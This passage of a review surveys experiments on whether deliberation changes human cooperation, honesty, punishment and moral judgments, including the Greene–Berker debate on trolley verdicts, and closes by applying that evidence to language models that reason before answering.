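|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | 42.8% |
| Fair, fair | 39.6% |
| Fair, selfish | 7.6% |
| Selfish, fair | 8.8% |

Most people kept their first choice, and those who changed it were almost equally likely to become fairer or more selfish. About 15% of the final selfish choices and 18% of the final fair ones replaced a different first choice. The other studies, which included the public goods game and decisions about rejecting unfair offers, led to the same conclusion, that neither generosity nor selfishness usually required people to correct an opposite impulse.

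Bago and colleagues asked a separate group to choose only once, without a deadline, to check whether the first answer had anchored the second. This group chose selfishly 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the final choices in the main study, and the difference could be due to chance.

The first answers may have involved more deliberation than intended. People with no deadline took only about 2.5 seconds over each choice, so a four-second limit hardly hurried anyone, though the memory task may have made it harder to deliberate. The choices were also similar, so participants could have deliberated early in the session, settled on a policy and then repeated it quickly. Even so, very few people became more selfish when they had unlimited time for a final answer.

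### Giving without a return

How much people contribute in a public goods game depends on both their generosity and their guesses about what the other players will do. The *dictator game* removes the guesswork because one person decides how much money to share with someone who has no say. Charitable donations work in much the same way.

*Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 22 studies of decisions about giving, with 60 experiments and 12,574 people. Encouraging intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations (interval −0.070 to 0.041). The estimates for cognitive load, time pressure, depletion and instructions to use intuition were all between −0.034 and 0.021. Any general effect on giving must therefore be very small in either direction.

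Eight of the 60 experiments found significantly less giving under intuition and five found significantly more. Chance alone should produce about three significant results, so either intuition works differently in different settings or researchers were more likely to report striking findings. Fromell's group tested whether the effect of intuition varied with gender, the size of the stakes, the type of recipient and several other factors. They found mixed evidence that it depended on whether the choice was framed as giving or taking, and no support for the other factors.

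Rand, Brescoll and colleagues reported in *Social heuristics and social roles* that intuition increased giving among women but not men. They suggested that giving becomes a habit for women because other people expect them to be generous and punish them when they are not. The larger analysis instead found that intuition had a slightly negative effect on giving for both sexes, significant only among men, with no reliable difference between the sexes.

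Some people may have to overcome a selfish impulse in order to give, while others may have to overcome a generous impulse in order to keep the money. Averages could hide this difference. Fromell's group therefore tested whether choosing between self-interest and generosity depletes willpower, as it should for both kinds of people. They found no sign that it does, but the test adds little given the doubts about whether using willpower depletes it.

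### Honesty

Lying for money also sets self-interest against a moral norm. Some researchers think honesty is automatic and people need to think in order to lie, while others think people are tempted to cheat and need self-control to tell the truth. A 2019 meta-analysis by Nils Köbis and colleagues found that encouraging people to rely on intuition made them lie more when the lie harmed an abstract victim, such as the experimenter, but not when it harmed a particular person.

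*Intuition or Deliberation?* (Yin and Zhang, 2025) also considered the liar's character. The researchers gave a personality questionnaire to 500 Chinese teenagers and a dice game to those with very high or low scores, then picked 40 who seemed especially honest and 40 who seemed especially dishonest. These teenagers played a spot-the-difference game in which they could claim to have found differences they had not seen. To encourage intuition, the researchers used cognitive load and a deadline of 1.2 seconds, half the time that similar teenagers had needed without pressure.

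When lying hurt nobody, intuition made the honest group more honest and the dishonest group less honest. When lying cost another person money, intuition made both groups more honest. The first result fits the social heuristics hypothesis, which predicts that people acting on intuition will fall back on their habits. But the study selected participants from the extremes, so the effects may be smaller among ordinary teenagers, and with 40 people in each group the findings need replication.

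The result for lies that hurt someone is harder to interpret. If a dishonest teenager's habit is to lie, relying on intuition should not make them truthful just because the lie has a victim. They may have a separate habit of not harming people, but a theory that adds a new habit to explain each result predicts very little.

### Punishing people who don't cooperate

People often pay to punish those who exploit others, even strangers they will never meet again. In the ultimatum game, rejecting an unfair offer costs both players money. Studies of decision time and cognitive load in this game have produced mixed results, ranging from more rejection under intuition to less. Rejections are also hard to interpret, because a player might reject an offer to punish it or simply to refuse to cooperate with it.

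Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) separated the decision to cooperate from the decision to punish in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*. Their participants played 20 rounds of a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gains 10 cents if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 10 cents and the other gains 20. Afterwards, participants could spend a few cents to take ten times as much from their partner, who was in fact a computer program.

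The researchers also had to separate punishment for a reason from a general readiness to punish anyone. If m is the probability that a cooperator punishes a partner for failing to cooperate, and b is the probability of punishing regardless, then

probability of punishing = m + (1 − m) × b

If m is 0.50 and b is 0.10, cooperators punish such partners 55% of the time. If pressure lowers m to 0.45 and raises b to 0.20, they punish them 56% of the time. The overall rate hardly changes, even though people punish less often for a reason and more often at random.

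In the first experiment, 206 people had either five seconds for each decision or as long as they liked. Time pressure lowered m, which the researchers call *moral punishment*, and raised b. This fits the view that people need to think before they will pay to uphold a norm, but careless answering would produce the same result. The second experiment, with 508 people, is more convincing. Making people stop and think for 30 seconds before the punishment decision raised m and left b unchanged. It also made people who had not cooperated more likely to punish other non-cooperators, so deliberation did not just make people more principled.

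The same participants cooperated less often than people who had no pause, even though they could decide whether to cooperate without delay. Knowing that they would have to think about punishment may have made them more calculating throughout. If so, the instruction to deliberate made people both less willing to help a stranger and more willing to pay to punish one.

In the third experiment, 527 people had 30 seconds to think. Half were told to consider whether punishing would be profitable, and half whether their partner had behaved unfairly and deserved punishment. The group that thought about profit engaged in less morally motivated punishment. No group was free to choose what to think about, so the experiment can't show which instruction changed people's behaviour. But everyone had the same amount of time, so the result is good evidence that what people deliberate about matters.

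### Thought and self-interest

*The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), a meta-analysis of cooperation, giving, honesty, reciprocity and deontological choices, is the broadest attempt to explain these results. In his 2019 review, Capraro had tried to extend the social heuristics hypothesis to every one-off game. On that account, intuition leads people to do what would work best in the game's everyday counterpart. In 2024 he proposed instead that intuition mainly protects people from harm. In this view, it makes people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when this could put the person doing the harm at risk), and object to having less than someone else.

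Self-protection could explain why hurried people take more from a common pot, or lie when only the experimenter loses, but it fits the punishment experiments less well. Someone who has just lost 10 cents while their partner gained 20 has good reason to object to having less, yet hurried people were less likely to punish for this. Capraro could answer that punishing costs money too, but then self-protection is a reason both to punish and not to punish, so it cannot predict which people will do.

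The evidence as a whole suggests that deliberation does not, on average, make people much more selfish or much more generous. Encouraging people to rely on intuition changes cooperation by about one percentage point when the emotion experiments are excluded, and it barely changes giving. The stakes were usually less than a few dollars, however, so deliberation might still make people more selfish when they have more to lose.

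People's understanding and expectations seem to affect cooperation more than how long they think. In the experiments with 3,653 people, Isler and colleagues found that those who knew which choice was best for the group contributed 6.95 tokens out of ten, compared with 5.14 for those who did not. People who knew which choice was best for themselves contributed slightly less than those who did not (6.13 against 6.61). These are correlations, and more cooperative people may pay more attention to the group's interests. But the 1.81-token gap linked to knowing what was best for the group is several times larger than the 0.3-token gap between hurried and delayed people in the five-second experiment. The strongest influence on contributions was a willingness to cooperate if others did, together with the belief that they would.

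## Whether deliberation makes moral judgments more accurate

To test whether deliberation improves moral judgment, researchers need a standard of accuracy. There is no agreed list of right answers to moral dilemmas, and each obvious standard rests on an assumption.

| Standard | A judgment is better if | What the standard assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A true moral theory | It matches what the theory implies | We know which theory is true |
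| Expert agreement | It is closer to what specialists think | Specialists judge better than other people, and agree |
| Consistency | It stays the same when only irrelevant details change | We can tell which details are irrelevant |
| Use of the facts | It reflects what the story states, such as how many people will die | Those facts matter, and people believe the story |
| Reflective endorsement | The person still accepts it after careful thought | Careful thought does not itself mislead people |

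The first standard gives opposite results under different moral theories. Rehren's pooled estimate implies that deliberation raises approval of a sacrifice from 50% to just under 53%. That change gives nearly three people in 100 a better verdict if utilitarians are right about these dilemmas, but a worse one if the sacrifices are wrong.

Expert agreement is little help in judging accuracy because the experts disagree. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect, and about 60% said it is.

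Reflective endorsement, as a standard of accuracy, lets people judge by their own values, but it is close to circular because if a verdict counts as accurate whenever someone accepts it after careful thought, careful thought can never make a verdict worse. A safer approach is to ask people which details ought to matter, then test whether other details affect their verdicts. This tests consistency, and Greene's best-known argument about accuracy starts from such a test.

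### Greene's case for utilitarian verdicts

Greene argued in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* that psychology gives us reason to distrust deontological intuitions, and the philosopher Peter Singer made a similar case in 2005. The fullest version is by Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, divide it into a direct and an indirect argument. The direct argument has two premises:

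1. Whether the agent uses personal force strongly influences people's verdicts in trolley cases.
2. Personal force makes no moral difference in such cases.

It follows that something irrelevant influences these verdicts, so they are at least somewhat unreliable.

There is good evidence for the first premise from experiments by Greene, Cushman and colleagues in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009) and from the later study in 45 countries. People's doubts that the push would stop the trolley explain little of their objection to it, since controlling for those doubts reduced the gap between Switch and Footbridge by only about 10%.

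The second premise is a moral claim, which no experiment can establish. Greene defends it by arguing that if a friend phoned from the tracks to ask for advice, we would not say that it depends on whether they would have to push the man or could use a switch. Many philosophers seem to agree. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them whether harming one person to help several is worse if the agent does it face to face, about six in ten said it makes no difference. Among the rest, more said it was better than said it was worse.

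But the direct argument does not show which verdicts are wrong. People may be too sensitive to personal force when they reject the push, or not sensitive enough to the death they cause when they approve of flipping the switch. Greene acknowledges this, and the indirect argument is meant to settle it:

1. When a moral problem is unfamiliar, we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic responses.
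2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
3. Automatic emotional responses produce deontological verdicts, and conscious reasoning produces utilitarian ones.

So when a problem is unfamiliar, we should trust utilitarian verdicts more.

By "unfamiliar" Greene means that evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared us for the problem. Our automatic responses come from these three sources, so he thinks it would take a "cognitive miracle" for them to be reliable on problems for which none of the three has prepared us. His examples include climate change, global poverty and terrorism. In a talk, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compared the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are efficient but inflexible, and good judgment needs both modes. He therefore does not claim that deliberation improves every moral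 judgment. For example, someone who sees a child fall into a pond does not need to deliberate.

The first premise is plausible but hard to apply, because a problem can be familiar under one description and unfamiliar under another. Few people have faced a runaway trolley, but every society has experience of people killing an innocent person to benefit others. Conscious reasoning can also go wrong on new problems, because nobody finds out afterwards whether they weighed the considerations correctly.

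The third premise is the weakest. Dale and Gawronski challenge it with results from the CNI model. Asking people what they would do themselves, instead of what is acceptable, should strengthen any emotional aversion to harm. Asking this way raised the preference for inaction (I) but lowered sensitivity to norms (N). Defenders could answer that I is the measure of the aversion. But in a 2018 experiment, putting people in a happy mood, which supposedly dulls the aversion, lowered N and left I unchanged. To explain both results, defenders would have to say that emotion works through I in one case and through N in the other. This is a serious problem for a simple link between emotion and deontological verdicts, though emotion could affect N and I by separate routes.

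In the two-response experiments, most people who approved of a sacrifice after reflection had already approved of it under pressure. If their first answer came from an immediate sense that five deaths are worse than one, that answer was automatic too, and the first premise gives us no reason to trust it more than the horror people feel at the push.

### Whether the psychology does any work

The philosopher Selim Berker raised the most influential objection to the argument. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), he contends that either the argument is bad or the neuroscience contributes nothing to it.

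He first answers some tempting arguments that Greene and Singer may not have intended. One is that we should ignore deontological verdicts because they come from emotion. This assumes without argument that emotions mislead us, whereas a long philosophical tradition holds that they help us notice what matters. Another is that emotional responses are unreliable because they are mental shortcuts. Psychologists can call shortcuts in probability unreliable because they know the right answers, but we could say the same of shortcuts in ethics only if we already knew the right answers there.

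Berker also rejects an argument from evolution. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, so Greene and Singer suggest that we evolved a strong aversion to that kind of violence. But an evolutionary origin can't discredit only deontological intuitions, because evolution presumably shaped utilitarian intuitions too. It also shaped our capacity for mathematics and science, which nobody rejects on those grounds. Someone could reply that our ancestors needed accurate arithmetic to survive but didn't need accurate moral beliefs. That would count against all moral intuitions, unless they also showed that evolution favoured accuracy in utilitarian ones.

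Berker thinks the best argument is the one about irrelevant features. He points out that it is just as strong without any mention of emotion or the brain. It depends only on which features of a case affect people's verdicts and whether those features are morally relevant, and we have to judge their relevance by moral reflection. A deontologist might argue in the same way that utilitarian verdicts fail to account for something important, namely that the five survivors' gain does nothing to compensate the person who dies, so this kind of argument leaves the dispute unsettled.

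Berker also doubts that we know which features deontological verdicts respond to. In a case by philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can push the turntable to swing them clear, but the turntable will hit and kill a bystander. This is a personal harm under the definition Greene's group used in 2001, yet Kamm thinks the push is permissible. Greene has conceded that the definition was wrong. His later experiments suggest that people object most when the agent uses personal force and the victim's death is a means of saving the others. This weakens the second premise, because many philosophers think it matters whether a death is a means. Greene suspects that psychology will undermine this distinction too, but he would need a separate argument for that.

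Greene (2010) accepts that his argument needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science useless (*Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, circulated as work in progress). If studies show that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in capital cases, we still need the premise that race ought to be irrelevant to conclude that some of these decisions are unfair. No study can establish that premise, but without the studies we might never have known that the juries were unfair.

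Greene is right about this, and Berker is right about the brain scans. Their positions are closer than they sound, since Greene says he never meant to draw moral conclusions from scans alone and regards his theory as psychological. In the direct argument, experiments on personal force play the same role as the jury studies in his example. The scans matter only to the indirect argument, as part of the evidence for its third premise.

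In the jury example, the direct argument also leaves open which decisions to reverse. If juries convict black defendants more often than white defendants on the same evidence, they may be too harsh on black defendants, too lenient on white defendants, or both, so the studies would prove only that something is wrong.

Berker also argues that if emotion distorts moral judgment, the patients with prefrontal damage whom Greene cites as evidence for his theory should judge better than other people, because they have less emotion. Yet many of them make disastrous decisions in their own lives. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks emotion generally makes judgment worse, but it doesn't address Greene's claim about unfamiliar problems, because the patients' troubles mostly concern money, work and relationships.

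### Deliberate does not mean correct

A cruder mistake is to assume that a deliberate answer must be right. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, traces this assumption to early research on reasoning. People who stopped to think did better on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, and some readers concluded that deliberation is inherently correct. If they also believe that utilitarian verdicts come from deliberation, they may infer that those verdicts are correct. De Neys rejects both premises, and cites the two-response experiments against the claim that utilitarian verdicts come from deliberation.

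His counterexample to the first step comes from a 2007 study by Sian Beilock and Marci DeCaro. They asked people questions such as whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder. The deliberate method is to subtract and then divide, which gives 6. A quicker method is to notice that all the numbers are even and guess that there is no remainder. On questions where the shortcut worked, people with lower scores on tests of cognitive capacity did better than those with higher scores. The high scorers did the full calculation more often and sometimes made mistakes.

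The shortcut would fail on (32 − 6) / 4, where the numbers are again all even but the answer is 6 with a remainder of 2. A researcher who used only questions like the first would conclude that intuition is more accurate, and one who used only questions like the second would conclude the opposite. Studies of moral dilemmas could mislead in the same way. Nearly all the standard dilemmas pit an immediate aversion against saving more lives, so even if we knew the right answers, the results would apply only to problems of that kind.

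### Order and wording

Consistency is easier to test because researchers need only change something that nobody thinks should matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order and wording of dilemmas. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. (Rehren lists the study with 2,686 participants instead of 1,418, so his total of 14,003 is probably too high.)

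Each participant judged Switch and one other case, in random order. The other case was Push, a version of Footbridge, for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, the agent pulls a lever to open a trapdoor and drop the victim in front of the boxcar. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The researchers asked half of the participants to think of arguments on both sides, variants of the case, and other ways to describe it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

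| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People rated flipping the switch a full point worse if they had just judged one of the other cases. The order also affected whether they saw a moral difference between the cases. Of those who saw Switch first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first.

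Reflection did not reduce these order effects, although it raised the median time people took on the first case from 49 seconds to 98. Philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. The study had a 95% chance of detecting even a small reduction in either comparison.

An order effect isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and so have a good reason to judge it more harshly. But people who had time to consider variants of the case could have noticed this in either order. If they had, the gap between verdicts in the two orders should have narrowed.

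Moral judgments that change with the wording of the options are harder to defend. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so they were told that 600 people would die under Programme A.

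| Group | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Because each philosopher read a randomly assigned wording, we can infer that at least 47 in every 100 would have chosen differently if they had read the other one. This holds whether or not the gamble is the better choice. Reflection again made no detectable difference.

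The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 will die" as "at least 600". If so, it would make sense to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. People who read the wording this way should have done so every time, but when all the participants then judged a similar story with the opposite wording, their choices were closer to an even split.

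These results are strong evidence that a general request to reflect does not make judgments more consistent. They are weaker evidence about deliberation itself, because no group had to hurry. Academics who spend 49 seconds on a short scenario have already deliberated, so the comparison was between some deliberation and more. Participants were also not asked to restate each option in the other wording and check whether their preference stayed the same, which would have been the most useful thing to do.

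### What reflection did change

In the study, reflection made both Push and Drop seem worse and had no significant effect on Switch. As a result, 39% of the people who reflected gave both of their cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. This is the opposite of what Greene's model predicts.

The published coefficients imply that reflection raised the rating of Push by about 0.3 points and the rating of Drop by about 0.7, shrinking the gap from roughly 1.0 to 0.6. Push and Drop differ mainly in personal force, so if personal force is irrelevant, reflection made people more consistent. But it did so by making them judge Drop, the trapdoor case, more harshly, not by making them more accepting of Push. The difference between 0.3 and 0.7 is only slightly larger than chance would readily produce, and the researchers did not set out to test it, so it needs replication.

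Reflection also widened the gap between judgments of Drop and Switch. Both cases involve a lever, but the victim's death is a means in Drop and a side effect in Switch. A philosopher who accepts the doctrine of double effect would call this an improvement, and a utilitarian would call it a new inconsistency. A consistency test can't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about which details are relevant.

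### Experts

Some philosophers defend relying on intuitions about cases by saying that training improves those intuitions. Tobia and his colleagues point out that for this defense to work, philosophers' intuitions must be less likely than other people's to depend on irrelevant factors, not just different.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for a level of expertise that protects people from order effects and did not find one. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them, and 20% claimed expertise, but none of these groups showed smaller order effects. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, but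 the results don't suggest that specialists are immune to order effects.

Poor reasoning does not explain this. Other studies have found that philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and that philosophy graduate students are better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments. Skill in reasoning doesn't seem to help people who don't realise that the order of the questions is affecting them. But even philosophers who were familiar with framing effects were still influenced by the framing of the disease story.

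Expertise may not protect people's principles from order effects either. After judging the cases, 32% of the philosophers who had seen Drop said that face-to-face harm is morally better than harm at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. Among the other academics, 60% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Push and 50% after seeing Drop, although the doctrine treats those two cases alike. Participants apparently adjusted their principles to fit the verdicts they had just given. This is a problem for reflective endorsement as a standard, because what people endorse on reflection may depend on which example they considered first. The evidence is mixed, though, because an earlier study by the same researchers found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine, and this one did not.

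### When thinking helps people excuse themselves

Who performs an act should not normally affect how fair it is. In 2008, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested whether it affects how fair people judge the act to be. Participants had to divide two tasks, one short and easy and the other long and tedious, between themselves and a stranger. They could let a computer assign the tasks at random, but most took the easy one. They then rated how fairly they had acted. Another group watched someone else make the same choice and rated how fairly that person had acted.

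In one case, deliberation made moral judgment less consistent. People judged their own behaviour more leniently than others judged the same behaviour in a stranger. But when they had to remember a string of digits while giving the rating, they were as critical of themselves as observers were of the stranger. The natural explanation is that people recognise at once that they have been unfair, and need working memory to justify it to themselves.

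Carelessness probably doesn't explain the result, since distracted people had no obvious reason to become harsher towards themselves in particular. But the result applies to people who had already acted selfishly and had something to excuse. Participants in sacrificial dilemmas have nothing to excuse, which may be one reason deliberation does not consistently bias their judgments.

Philosophers show a related inconsistency. Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich found that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether they or someone else was the agent in the story. The effect was about as large as among other people, but in the opposite direction.

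### Accidents and intentions

Deliberation looks more helpful when people have to judge an accident. Most adults blame someone less for unintended harm, and legal systems generally do the same. In 2013, Marine Buon and colleagues showed people animated cartoons in which a character harmed another deliberately or by accident. People who could concentrate judged the accidental harm leniently. When people had a difficult second task, they gave more weight to the harm than to the character's innocent intention, and judged the accident harshly.

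The distracted participants could still work out what the character had intended, but they seem to have needed working memory to let that fact soften their first reaction. If intentions ought to matter more than results, their judgments were worse because they made less use of a relevant fact. Most people accept that premise for accidents, but not in every case. Many think a drunk driver who kills someone deserves more blame than one who gets home safely, although both made the same choice.

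People should also consider the number of lives at stake, but the evidence on whether deliberation helps them do so is harder to interpret. In a time-pressure experiment by Trémolière and Bonnefon, quoted in *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, the number of lives influenced people more when they were hurried, but perhaps only because people with time to think already found the smaller number sufficient.

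### Cases where both theories agree

Researchers can avoid the dispute between moral theories by using congruent dilemmas, where going against both norms and consequences is a mistake whichever theory is true. The CNI model uses two kinds, one in which acting is wrong and one in which failing to act is wrong. If we average the two, its equations give

share of mistaken answers = (1 − C) × (1 − N) / 2

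A general preference for inaction doesn't change the total number of mistakes, because it prevents as many of one kind as it causes of the other. We can therefore use published values of C (sensitivity to consequences) and N (sensitivity to moral norms) to work out whether deliberation reduced mistakes. The table shows the results for the two cognitive load experiments by Gawronski's group and the three experiments on thinking about reasons by Ng and colleagues.

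| Experiment | Mistakes with less deliberation | Mistakes with more deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| First load experiment | 31% | 30% |
| Second load experiment | 30% | 28% |
| First reasons experiment | 24% | 21% |
| Second reasons experiment | 16% | 13% |
| Third reasons experiment | 14% | 12% |

People made fewer mistakes with more deliberation in all five experiments. The differences under load could easily be due to chance. The differences in the reasons experiments are more reliable, because thinking about reasons raised N significantly each time. Extra thought alone did not have this effect. In the third reasons experiment, people who stopped to think about their intuitions made mistakes 15% of the time, slightly more often than people who trusted them.

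Comparisons between people also suggest that deliberation helps them keep track of what a story says. Simpson's more reflective participants were less likely to expect someone to die for no net benefit, and Moore, Clark and Kane found more consistent judgments among people with more working memory. Neither result shows that deliberation caused the difference.

This is the best evidence that deliberation makes moral judgments more accurate by a standard that both utilitarians and deontologists can accept, but the gain is only two or three answers in every 100. Some of that gain may not be real, because Baron and Goodwin found far fewer mistakes in two of these dilemmas when they judged answers by participants' own views of what norms and consequences favoured. A better test of deliberation would count mistakes that way.

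## What the human evidence predicts for language models that reason before answering

Many language models can answer a question immediately or first generate text that works through it, which is called *machine deliberation*. Researchers can often switch this deliberation on or off without changing anything else. They can't do this with people, who always think a little and who remember their first answer when asked again. Experiments on models could therefore isolate the effect of deliberation better than experiments on humans. The human evidence should help predict the results, provided that researchers describe that evidence correctly.

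Cognitive load in the 2008 experiment slowed utilitarian verdicts but did not make them rarer, and Rehren's pooled effect of deliberation on verdicts was close to zero. A model that reasons without becoming more utilitarian is therefore not departing from the human pattern. Some recent papers on AI nevertheless treat it as settled that deliberation makes people more utilitarian. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) opens by stating that people who deliberate rationally are more utilitarian, and *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2008 experiment for the claim that deliberation facilitates utilitarian judgment.

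### How far the analogy goes

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each new token depends on all the text before it. When a model reasons before answering, its answer therefore depends on the reasoning text as well as the prompt. The reasoning gives the model more computation, but it also adds content, such as a count of the lives at stake or a statement of a rule.

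| In people | Closest counterpart in a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive first answer | Answer without reasoning text | Developers shape it on purpose |
| Aversion to harming someone | None known | Refusals can look similar |
| Time pressure | Limit on reasoning length | Some models exceed the limit |
| Cognitive load | Perhaps a second task in the prompt | The text of the dilemma stays available throughout |
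| Deliberation | Reasoning text | The text may not show what produced the answer |

A model's immediate answer has different origins from a human intuition. It comes partly from human writing, including many careful arguments about trolley problems, and partly from later training in which developers reward the answers they want. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared two models built on the same Llama 3.1 weights (the numbers a model learns in training), one given its later training by Meta and the other by the research institute Ai2. An incentive to break a moral norm widened the gap between what Meta's version judged right and what it chose by about 3 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on Ai2's version.

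Models' immediate answers also don't respond to the same things as human judgments. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, with reasoning switched off. Stressing the benefits of breaking the rule changed the models' verdicts most on average. In a survey of 132 people, replacing a stranger with someone close shifted verdicts by 12 percentage points, while stressing the benefits shifted them by 8. If a model's immediate answers worked like the emotional response in Greene's theory, consequences should not have been the strongest influence.

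*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) also gives little reason to equate a model's answers with human intuition. It compares models' verdicts with "System 1" and "System 2" votes from people and finds about the same agreement with both. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 77% and 78% in one setting. The comparison is informative only if the two sets of human votes differed enough.

A refusal does not necessarily indicate an aversion to harm. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" in Switch, 14% of its answers approved, and most of the rest avoided the question. When the prompt described the case in full, 100% approved. The model had no stable objection to the sacrifice, and the wording of the short prompt had apparently triggered its safety training.

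Limits on reasoning length need a manipulation check, just as deadlines do. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens the models used. GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 tokens at every limit, so the three limits did not test different levels of deliberation. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its answers. A strictly enforced limit would prevent such overruns, but it can cut a model off halfway through an argument.

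A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorts models' reasoning about trolley-style choices by moral theory, which is useful for describing the text. But in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that some models justified their choices with lofty principles that the choices did not match. They also found that telling 13 models to reason step by step made no significant difference to the level of principle the models appealed to.

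Models may also have learned what people expect of deliberation. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, found that people rated slow, careful reasoners above intuitive ones even when both had the same record of accuracy. ChatGPT showed the same preference. A model told to reason might therefore show a kind of demand effect, giving the answer that its training text associates with careful thought. The finding also suggests that users may trust a reasoned answer more even when it is no better.

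### Rival predictions

The human research suggests five predictions for what reasoning will do to a model's moral verdicts.

| Basis | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective model | Approval of sacrifices clearly rises, because reasoning replaces initial rejections | No rise, or most final approvals were there from the start |
| Pooled human experiments | The average shift is small, and its direction depends on the dilemma | A large shift in one direction across most dilemmas |
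| Competing intuitions | Reasoning mostly confirms the first answer, and changes occur where that answer was uncertain | Frequent reversals of answers the model almost always gave at first |
| Experiments on thinking about reasons | Sensitivity to norms (N) rises | N stays the same or falls |
| Evidence on accuracy | Answers improve only where a standard exists and the first answer misread the facts | No improvement in such cases, or equal improvement where the facts were already clear |

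Several of these could be true together. Reasoning could confirm most answers, for example, and still make a model slightly more sensitive to norms.

A simple count of changed answers can't test any of them, because models usually choose tokens partly at random and so may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model approves with probability p without reasoning and q with it, the chance that one answer of each kind will differ is

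p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If p and q are both 0.8, the answers will differ 32% of the time even though reasoning has no effect. Taking the majority of three answers in each condition reduces this to about 19%. Researchers therefore need to know how often a model changes its answer when they repeat the question without changing anything.

### Is there a utilitarian shift?

The corrective model seemed to gain support in 2025, when Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave far more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. Himmelreich tested the idea with four OpenAI models and four wordings, collecting 100 answers for each combination. In Switch, all four models approved of pulling the lever at least 94% of the time when Himmelreich described the case in full or asked whether pulling it was permissible. The table shows how often they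 approved of the push in Footbridge.

| Model | Original wording | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Full description | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasons first) | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasons first) | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

The results with the full description match what the corrective model predicts, but the results for the permissibility question do not, because the highest approval came from GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason first. GPT-4o-mini may tend to answer "yes" whatever the question, since it also did so in Switch when Himmelreich reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". More importantly, the four language models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so even a consistent gap would not show that reasoning caused it.

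Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested the same five models with reasoning switched on and off. The 100 scenarios included 15 trolley problems and similar cases. For each scenario, Madur took the majority of three answers in each mode and compared the two results. The models also chose a label for their moral outlook, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological".

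| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning did not shift the models' self-labels in a consistent direction. DeepSeek called itself utilitarian slightly more often with reasoning (48%) than without it (43%), GPT-5.5 chose both main labels more often, and the other three models hardly changed. Sauter and Schirmer also report only marginal differences when they switched reasoning on.

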